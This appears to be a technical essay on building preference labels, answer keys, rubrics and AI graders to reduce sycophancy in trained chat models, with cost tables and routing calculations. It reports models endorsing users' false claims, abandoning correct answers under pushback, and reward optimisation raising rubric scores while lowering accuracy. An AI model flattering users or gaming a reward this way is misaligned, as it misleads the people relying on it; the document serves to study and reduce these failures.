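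Each criterion also needs careful wording. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used an AI judge to look for faults in HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark. The judge flagged 29.6% of criteria for bundling several checks together and 65.4% for being misaligned or too rigid, though the paper warns that how much bundling is detected depends strongly on the judge. If a criterion asks whether a response "acknowledges the user's worry and corrects the claim", a grader may give credit to a response that only acknowledges the worry. Splitting the criterion in two allows the correction to carry more points than the sympathy.

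Developers already use rubric scores for training as well as evaluation. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), GPT-4.1 marks each HealthBench criterion as met or not, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Anything the rubric omits therefore has no direct effect on the reward. Farrow and colleagues cite work in which optimising rubric scores made responses more complete but less accurate. A long response can collect points for many minor criteria, so the penalty for endorsing a dangerous claim should be larger than the total a response could earn on all the other criteria.

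### Where no fact decides

A personal conflict may have no factual answer to use as a reference. One substitute is a community's verdict. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, all of which commenters had agreed showed the poster to be at fault. On average, models validated users, avoided direct guidance or accepted the user's framing on these posts 46 percentage points more often than the commenters did. Such a verdict could also serve as a reference for labelling, since a response that takes the poster's side contradicts it.

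The commenters heard only one side, however, and people who comment on Reddit don't represent chatbot users as a whole. Cheng and colleagues describe such judgements as a pragmatic baseline and leave open what ideal behaviour would be. A developer should probably use as references only disputes with a lopsided vote, such as a 95–5 verdict against someone who shouted at a waiter, and leave out close ones, such as a 55–45 split over who should pay for a wedding.

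Their retold disputes offer a check that depends less on the community being right, since a model shouldn't clear both parties. But a developer shouldn't reward consistency alone, because a model could be consistent by siding with the wrong party both times. Rewarding the model only when its two verdicts are opposite and match the community's would prevent this. GPT-4o wrote the retold versions, so the developer should also check that the model isn't recognising GPT-4o's style.

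Contested and value-based claims, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues label separately, need a different kind of reference, one that describes how a good response handles the claim:

- If informed people disagree, as they do about whether remote work is more productive, the response should give the main evidence on both sides and shouldn't present the user's view as settled.
- If the claim rests on faith or values, the response can help the user reason from it without declaring it correct, and should still correct any factual errors in the argument.
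- If nobody can verify the claim, as with a colleague's motives, the response shouldn't state the user's guess as fact.

For contested questions, the developer can also write two versions of the prompt in which the user holds opposite opinions. The two responses should present much the same evidence.

Examples of past decisions help a grader with cases that these rules don't settle. Bhattacharjee and colleagues collected 126 difficult examples, put 27 of them in the grader's instructions, and tested the grader on the other 99. In 92.9% of those, it matched the label that five experts had agreed on after discussion. This shows that a grader can follow one team's decisions, but not that another team would make the same ones.

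### Building and maintaining an answer key

Even an established dataset needs checking before it can serve as an answer key. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) took 144 trivia questions from a published sycophancy benchmark and compared each answer with primary sources on the web. Fifteen answers, about 10%, could not be confirmed. The paper marked these as unresolved and excluded them without substituting easier questions. It kept a short supporting passage for each of the rest. All this was done before any model was tested, so a model's results couldn't influence which answers were accepted.

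A developer can extend that procedure to cover keys that stay in use for years:

1. **Source.** Write the user's claim as a neutral question, find a primary source, and save the passage that answers it. A link alone isn't enough, because the page may change.
2. **Date.** Record when the source appeared and the period the answer covers. "Which country was the largest producer of rice in 2020?" has a fixed answer, but the same question without the year doesn't.
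3. **Acceptable variants.** List other correct wordings, units and levels of detail. Also list answers that sound close but are wrong, starting with the user's own claim. For the muscle question, "inactivity can shrink muscle while body fat increases" is acceptable, and "unused muscle gradually becomes fat" is not.
4. **Second check.** Have another person answer the question from a different source before seeing the key. If the answers conflict, mark the item as unresolved until someone finds out why.
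5. **Expiry.** Set a review date that suits the subject. Drug guidance might need a review every year and tenancy law whenever the rules change, while the date of a battle may never need one.

The developer should store the version of the key with every label that depends on it, so that the affected labels are easy to find when an answer changes. The developer can then remove those labels or grade the responses again. It also helps to review a key early if several strong models agree on a different answer, or if an expert rater gives one. The key may still be right, but the disagreement justifies a few minutes of checking.

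### How a check can reward the wrong thing

A wrong reference answer does more damage than an occasional careless rater. Suppose 2% of reference answers wrongly endorse the user's claim. Random rater mistakes at that rate would have little effect on training. But a wrong reference answer produces the same mistake every time, so on those questions responses that agree with the user always beat those that disagree, and training pushes the model firmly towards the false answer. An outdated reference answer has the same effect and is harder to notice because it was once correct. When a wrong reference answer contradicts a user who is right, the model learns to dispute true claims instead.

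An automatic check can also reject correct answers because of their form. If the reference answer is "0.5", the program may reject "one half", and if it is "No", the program may reject a careful answer that begins with an exception. These rejections can also distort measured progress. Before training, the model in *Euston* ran out of space without giving a readable verdict on 38% of statements, and the program counted all of these as wrong. *Euston* estimates that about 18 of the 34 points of improvement in accuracy came from learning to finish with a verdict, and about 16 from better judgement. Developers should therefore report unreadable answers separately and have people read a sample of the rejected responses.

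The opposite failure is a correct answer inside a sycophantic response. A reply might begin "You clearly understand your body, and you're basically right", spend three paragraphs on how muscle turns soft without exercise, and end by saying that muscle and fat are different tissues. A check on the final answer would pass it, but many readers would still hold their misconception. The grader needs to read the whole response and penalise any sentence that endorses the false claim, but not ordinary kindness, such as telling the user that the mistake is common.

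A model can also give the right answer and then abandon it when the user pushes back, as OLMo 3 often did. Checking only the first reply would miss this, so some of the checked conversations should include a user who objects to a right answer, and the check should apply to the last reply. In others, the user should object to a wrong answer with good reason, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore every correction.

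Lastly, developers who rely on reference answers tend to focus on questions that have definite answers. They can produce thousands of mathematics problems more easily than a few hundred fair references for family disputes, and progress on the problems is easier to measure. This is a concern because, in the OLMo 3 results, sycophancy increased most on matters of opinion during the verifiable-reward stage. Narrow training can also harm other abilities. An earlier version of the *Euston* model, trained on a smaller set of statements, got better at spotting false theorems, but its score on a mathematics competition fell from 69% to 40%.

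A developer who adds answer keys should therefore keep using human labels to measure the agreement win rate on personal and moral conversations, separately from factual questions. If that rate rises while accuracy on the answer key improves, the training mix needs more of these conversations, which the key doesn't cover.

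## What each remedy costs and how to combine them

Most of the cost of a human preference label is the rater's time. Liu and colleagues report that the labels behind the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes each and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The third-party raters had search engines and AI assistants, so this range includes the use of tools. The estimate may be low for a company's budget, because some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay. Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so 10,000 pairs would take a similar team about a month.

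Experts cost much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tally by the job board AITraining.jobs, gives median advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance. On 4 December, these ranged from $24 an hour at one platform to $300 at another. Advertised rates don't show what experts end up earning or what platforms charge developers, and a range that wide probably also covers very different jobs.

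The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took about two minutes to compare two drafts, which would cost about $10 at $300 an hour. Harder items cost more. The annotators studied by CH-Wang and colleagues averaged 419 seconds on a pair of long responses about a source document, which would cost $35 at the same rate. A comparison that requires reading a 4,000-word tenancy agreement takes about 20 minutes and would cost about $100, or under $40 per comparison if the expert makes five from one reading.

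AI labels have cost less than human labels for years. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.06 for a GPT-4 label and $0.67 for a human one, excluding the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI labelling. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that three annotators cost ¥6.3 per pair, while GPT-3.5 could rank nine responses to a prompt for ¥0.32. A version that labelled mathematics and multiple-choice questions in several steps cost ¥0.03 more and improved overall accuracy by 9.75%. For current planning, Liu and colleagues assume $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for an AI label guided by human examples, and $0.01 for a bulk automatic check.

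User votes appeal to developers because they cost almost nothing. If users vote on 1% of a million daily conversations, the developer gets 10,000 labels in a day, which is more than the Skywork annotators produced in three weeks.

### The remedies side by side

The delays in this table are rough estimates for a project of about 10,000 pairs.

| Source of labels | Cost per label | Fixed cost | Supply | Delay | Items it suits | Cause it addresses |
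|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User votes (no remedy) | Almost nothing | A feedback button | Very large | None | Whether the response met the user's need | Neither |
| Third-party raters | $0.10–0.70 | Instructions, privacy safeguards | Large | Weeks | Claims most people can judge | Approval bias, some detection error |
| Domain experts | About $10 for two minutes | Recruiting and screening in each subject | Small | Weeks to months | Items in their own subject | Detection error |
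| More time | Pay for the extra minutes | Very little | Same raters, fewer labels each | Grows with the time allowed | Items with a document or a calculation to check | Detection error |
| Fact-checking tools | Included in the $0.10–0.70 | Software, a list of good sources | Large | Weeks | Published facts, code | Detection error |
| Reference answers | A few cents per check | Writing and updating each answer | Experts needed once per answer | Slow at first, then very short | Claims that recur and have a settled answer | Both |
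| AI graders | $0.01–0.05 | Expert labels to test them | Practically unlimited | Hours | Specific questions about a response | Depends on the grader and its instructions |

Reference answers are expensive to write but cheap to reuse. If one expert spends 20 minutes writing an answer and another spends 10 minutes checking it, the answer costs $150 at $300 an hour. After about 15 comparisons, it becomes cheaper than paying experts $10 per label. An answer that corrects a common misconception will easily be used that often, and so will an answer to a prompt that gets many sampled responses during training. An answer that corrects a user's misreading of their own contract probably won't.

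### Sending only some pairs to experts

A developer with a limited budget can have crowd workers label every pair and send only the riskiest pairs to experts. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, of which 1,000 are mixed. Crowd labels cost $0.50 each and are wrong on 35% of mixed pairs. Expert labels cost $10 each and are wrong on 10%. A filter flags 1,000 pairs for the experts, and 800 of these are mixed.

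| Process | Cost | Errors on mixed pairs | Extra cost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd only | $5,000 | 350 | |
| Crowd, then experts on flagged pairs | $15,000 | 150 | $50 |
| Experts only | $100,000 | 100 | $380 |

With routing, the experts make 80 errors on the 800 mixed pairs they see, and the crowd makes 70 on the 200 that the filter misses. Having experts label every pair would cost another $85,000 and avoid only 50 more errors, or $1,700 per error avoided.

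A scan that Blank and colleagues ran on OLMo 3's preference data is a good model for the filter. For each pair, Claude Sonnet 5 read the user's last message and both responses, which appeared in random order without showing which one had won. It recorded whether the user took a stance, whether that stance was true, false or unverifiable, and how far each response agreed with the stance on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer could flag every pair in which the stance is false or unverifiable and the two scores differ. At $0.05 a pair, scanning the whole dataset would cost $500.

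Each mixed pair that goes to an expert removes 0.25 errors on average, the difference between 35% and 10%. If $R$ is the share of all mixed pairs that the filter catches and $Q$ is the share of flagged pairs that are mixed, then

$$\text{errors left} = 350 - 250R, \qquad \text{extra cost per error avoided} = \frac{\$10}{0.25\,Q} = \frac{\$40}{Q}$$

The table shows what happens when the filter still flags 1,000 pairs but catches more or fewer of the mixed ones.

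| Mixed pairs caught | Errors left | Extra cost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 950 | 113 | $42 |
| 800 | 150 | $50 |
| 600 | 200 | $67 |
| 400 | 250 | $100 |
| 200 | 300 | $200 |
| 100 (flagging at random) | 325 | $400 |

Even a mediocre filter is a better use of money than having experts label every pair. Flagging generously is usually worthwhile too. If doubling the flags to 2,000 raises the number of mixed pairs caught from 800 to 950, the extra $10,000 avoids about 38 errors, or $267 per error avoided.

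But the filter's misses probably won't be random, because an AI filter may miss the same misconceptions that fool the crowd. Suppose half the mixed pairs are persuasive, with a crowd error rate of 55%, and half are clumsy, with a rate of 15%. If the filter catches 95% of the clumsy pairs but only 65% of the persuasive ones, it still catches 800 pairs, but about 180 errors remain instead of 150. Of these, 129 are on the persuasive pairs, which matter most in training.

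Developers can estimate how many mixed pairs the filter misses by having experts check a random sample of the unflagged pairs. In the original example, a sample of 500 would include about 11 mixed pairs. Given sampling error, the filter could be catching from 70% to 88% of all mixed pairs. The check would cost $5,000, but the sample doesn't need to grow with the dataset.

The example also leaves out some fixed costs. If the flagged pairs cover 40 subjects and each subject needs its own expert, screening every expert on 20 planted pairs costs $8,000. The experts also need control pairs, because the user is wrong in four out of five flagged pairs. Adding 600 pairs in which the user is right would make the split about even and cost another $6,000. With these costs and the filter, routing costs $29,500, or about $120 per error avoided. That is still well below $380, but the added costs are a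 reason to start with a few subjects that have many mixed pairs.

Routing can also fail when experts share the crowd's approval bias. In the earlier example of personal disputes, even expert labels favoured the agreeing response 53% of the time, so more expert labels would not stop the dataset from rewarding sycophancy. Written criteria for what a good response must do are probably a better use of the money.

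### When a second opinion adds nothing

Ten dollars could also buy 20 more crowd votes on a flagged pair. If each vote had an independent 35% chance of being wrong, the majority of 21 votes would be wrong 8% of the time, slightly less often than the expert. But extra votes can't correct errors that most of the crowd shares.

*JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for labels that people and AI graders check in sequence. In its example, the first rater prefers a response that is longer but worse, and two AI graders that also favour length then approve the label. A system that treats these approvals as independent becomes more confident with each one, and the paper proves that it can become almost certain of a wrong label.

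Treating two AI graders as independent when they make the same errors overstates how reliable a label is. Suppose a crowd label has a 65% chance of being right. If an AI grader that is right 80% of the time agrees with it, the chance rises to 88%. Agreement from a second, independent grader of the same quality would raise it to 97%. If the second grader repeats the first one's errors, the chance stays at 88%, and a developer who assumes independence and accepts every label above 95% will accept this one too early.

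*JABER* tracks two explanations for agreement together, that the label is right or that the checkers share a bias. It then chooses whether to accept the label, ask for another check, get a fresh label, send the pair to a final arbiter or leave it unresolved. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, this reduced the combined cost of checking and errors by 4.65% on average compared with tracking the two explanations separately. Planning several steps ahead, instead of one, saved 10.05%. The savings are modest, and the method assumes the developer already knows how often each kind of checker is wrong.

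The basic idea is useful even without the full method. After two similar graders agree on a mixed pair, any further money should go to a source likely to make different mistakes, such as a primary document or an expert. Planted pairs can help identify these sources.

### Can AI graders replace raters?

AI graders are the obvious way to label millions of pairs, and two recent studies suggest that they can recognise sycophancy about as consistently as people. In one, a study of emotional support by Chi and colleagues, Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5 scored responses that two clinically trained raters also scored. The AI graders' agreement with the experts' average scores ranged from a kappa of 0.63 to 0.72 across three types of behaviour. Lay raters missed many cases of endorsement, and their averaged ratings reached a kappa of only 0.41 on it, compared with 0.63 and 0.65 for the AI graders.

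The two experts agreed with each other on endorsement at only 0.40, but the graders weren't necessarily better than the experts. Averaging two people's scores removes some of their individual noise, which makes the average easier to match. The validation covered only 60 responses, and the researchers chose them to include a wide range of endorsement scores, which may also have raised agreement. The two graders agreed with each other at 0.75, more than either did with the experts. The graders may make some of the same mistakes, or the experts may have been noisier.

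In the second study, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 and research assistants read 160 conversations and mark which arguments from a fixed list a chatbot had raised. Claude agreed with the assistants 79.0% of the time, while the assistants agreed with one another 72.9% of the time. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that these figures are consistent with Claude being right 93% of the time and each assistant 84%.

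Claude did less well when it rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how much the chatbot agreed with the user. Its ratings correlated at 0.30 with the assistants' ratings, compared with 0.42 between the assistants themselves, although this difference could be due to chance. Claude gave an ordinary chatbot an average rating of 7.5, compared with 5.8 from people. AI graders therefore seem more reliable when they answer narrow questions, such as whether a response states that the user's claim is false, than when they give an overall impression.

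Both studies tested whether a grader can describe a response, but a preference label requires a choice between two responses. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 prompts in which a user expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model produced plain and sycophantic versions of a response to each prompt. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the sycophantic version about half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it about 75–85% of the time.

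If that preference carried over to the routing example, an AI grader would make 750 to 850 errors on the 1,000 mixed pairs, compared with the crowd's 350. It may not carry over, because the prompts contained opinions rather than false claims, and the sycophantic versions added a lot of praise. GPT-4o also wrote the responses, so it may have favoured its own style. All three graders are now out of date. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a grader that can recognise sycophancy when asked will also prefer the right response.

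The reward models in the same study, trained on existing preference data, chose sycophantic responses about as often as people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried an inexpensive correction: training reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated version is always marked as worse. This reduced the gap between how often the models and people chose the exaggerated version from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, averaged over five biases including length and jargon, with little change on a general benchmark. A developer who tries this for sycophancy should include examples where the user is right, or the reward model may learn to penalise all agreement.

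### How instructions make a grader sycophantic

A grader's instructions can also introduce approval bias. For their rubric experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with 3,602 values seen in real conversations and selected 20 that were likely to make a grader favour sycophancy. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but in the rubric for social harmony, Claude told graders to reward avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

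They trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B against each rubric for 1,000 steps. On average, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained to suppress them, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. The rate with a neutral rubric was 37.89%, so emphasising the values added only about two points. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at almost six points.

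The gap was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have widened it further. It was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

These results show what can go wrong but not how often, because a random selection of 20 values produced gaps in both directions and the researchers tested only one small model. Still, reading a rubric takes a few minutes, so a developer should look for any criterion that a response could meet by endorsing a false claim, and rewrite it so that support means a kind tone rather than agreement. The developer should then run the grader on planted pairs before training starts.

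A grader's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the responses. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, Gemini 3 Flash graded GPT-5 Mini's responses more accurately than its own, but GPT-5 Mini's grades were closer to people's on its own responses than on Gemini's. Developers should therefore test a grader separately on each model whose responses it will judge, since a rule against self-grading isn't enough.

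### Calibrating a grader on expert labels

The most promising way to use AI graders is to show them examples labelled by experts and test them on other expert labels. Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence for showing graders labelled examples, although their human labels came from trained annotators, not specialists. When AI graders filtered the training data without human examples, the reward model's benchmark score rose by only 0.1 points, which may be noise. Showing the graders similar pairs with human labels raised the score by another 0.9 points. When people filtered the data instead, the score rose by 2.3 points.

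They also relabelled their human-verified pairs in different ways and measured agreement with the original labels.

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI graders alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI graders guided by human labels | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with closely matching examples | 93% | 84% |

In the last two rows, the original labels came from people who had AI assistance, so some of the high agreement may come from errors they shared with the AI systems. None of the figures is specific to mixed pairs.

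Their process also includes a useful way to choose what to label next. It finds human-labelled pairs that the current reward model gets wrong and retrieves similar unlabelled pairs for each. If the model gets a pair right with probability $p$, the process retrieves $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, so it retrieves more when the model is less likely to be right. Starting this search from mixed pairs would direct the labelling towards sycophancy.

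Two other parts of the process need changing for this purpose. Annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide, which would leave out many of the moral disputes where labels can favour agreement most. The later, automatic stage also kept many labels without another check if they matched the reward model's preferences. If the reward model already favours agreement, the labels that need checking would match its preferences, so mixed pairs should always get another check.

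The paper suggests a way to spend $50,000, but the plan would exceed that budget. It allots $25,000 to 50,000 human labels and the other $25,000 to both 500,000 guided AI labels and several million bulk checks, although the guided labels alone would use all of the second $25,000. At the same prices, 50,000 human labels, 300,000 guided AI labels and a million bulk checks would cost exactly $50,000.

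Expert labels can also correct an AI grader's estimate of the agreement win rate. Suppose a grader labels 50,000 mixed pairs and favours the agreeing response in 42% of them. Experts label a random 500 of the same pairs. The grader's rate on that sample is 41% and the experts' is 27%, so the grader's rate is 14 points too high. Subtracting 14 from 42 gives an estimated expert rate of 28% for the whole set. If the grader and the experts disagree on 22% of the sample, the margin of error is about four points. The expert labels cost $5,000, compared with $500,000 for having experts label all 50,000 pairs.

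This corrects the estimate but not the labels. A reward model trained on the grader's choices would still learn from labels with a 42% agreement win rate. To improve the labels, the developer has to find the kinds of claim where the grader and the experts disagree most, then change the grader's instructions or send pairs involving those claims to experts.

### Why the gains don't add up

Several remedies reduce the same kind of error, so buying all of them can be wasteful. In the earlier example of a factual question, lay raters missed 40% of errors and experts missed 10%. A fifth of the raters who saw an error chose the agreeing response anyway. Suppose tools halve the share of errors each group misses.

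| Raters | Errors missed | Agreement win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lay | 40% | 42% |
| Lay, with tools | 20% | 31% |
| Expert | 10% | 26% |
| Expert, with tools | 5% | 23% |

Tools lower the rate by 11 points for lay raters but by less than three for experts. Most of what remains is approval bias. If better instructions halved that bias, the rate for experts with tools would drop from 23% to 13%. Once a process catches most errors, it is therefore better to spend a little on asking raters to put correctness first, or on hiding the user's opinion from them, than to buy better detection.

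Paying experts to use verification tools is still worthwhile when a missed error could hurt someone, as with a dangerous drug combination. It is also worthwhile where experts often don't know the specific fact, because they then miss more than the assumed 10% of errors.

### An order of work

The cheapest steps should come first, because they reduce the number of pairs that need expensive ones.

1. **Audit the existing labels.** Measure the agreement win rate separately for each type of claim, and keep a set of planted pairs that nobody uses for training. If the labels already favour correction in a category by a comfortable margin, leave that category alone.

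2. **Remove or discount user votes on disputed claims.** This costs nothing except data. Suppose a category has 10,000 user votes with an agreement win rate of 60% and 1,000 expert labels with a rate of 10%. Counted equally, they give a rate of about 55%. Each user vote would have to count for less than 0.4 of an expert label to bring the rate below 50%, and for 0.15 to bring it to 40%. Dropping the votes is simpler. They can still be useful for questions such as whether a response was clear.

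3. **Use reference answers where they exist.** In the routing example, suppose stored answers cover 400 of the 1,000 flagged pairs, including 320 of the mixed ones. An AI grader that checks responses against them, with a 12% error rate, would make about 38 errors and cost $20. Experts would label only the other 600 flagged pairs. The total, before fixed costs, would fall from $15,000 to about $11,000, with 156 errors left instead of 150.

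4. **Send the remaining flagged pairs to experts who have the right equipment.** They need the source documents, enough time to read them, and search results without an AI verdict. They should start with the most persuasive agreeing responses in the categories with the worst audit results. When they settle a claim that is likely to recur, they should write it up as a new reference answer, so that the next batch costs less.

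5. **Audit again after training.** Test the reward model and the chat model as well as the labels, with both true and false claims and with users who push back. AI graders are probably good enough to rank versions of a model. In *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for how models use stored memories, rankings based on human preferences followed automated sycophancy failure rates closely, with a correlation of −0.88. They can still misjudge the size of a change. When Conlon and Schwardmann made a chatbot more sycophantic, people's agreement ratings rose by 1.16 points and Claude's by only 0.68, so people should also rate a sample from each version. If the labels now favour correction but the model still gives in, check the reward model before paying for more labels.
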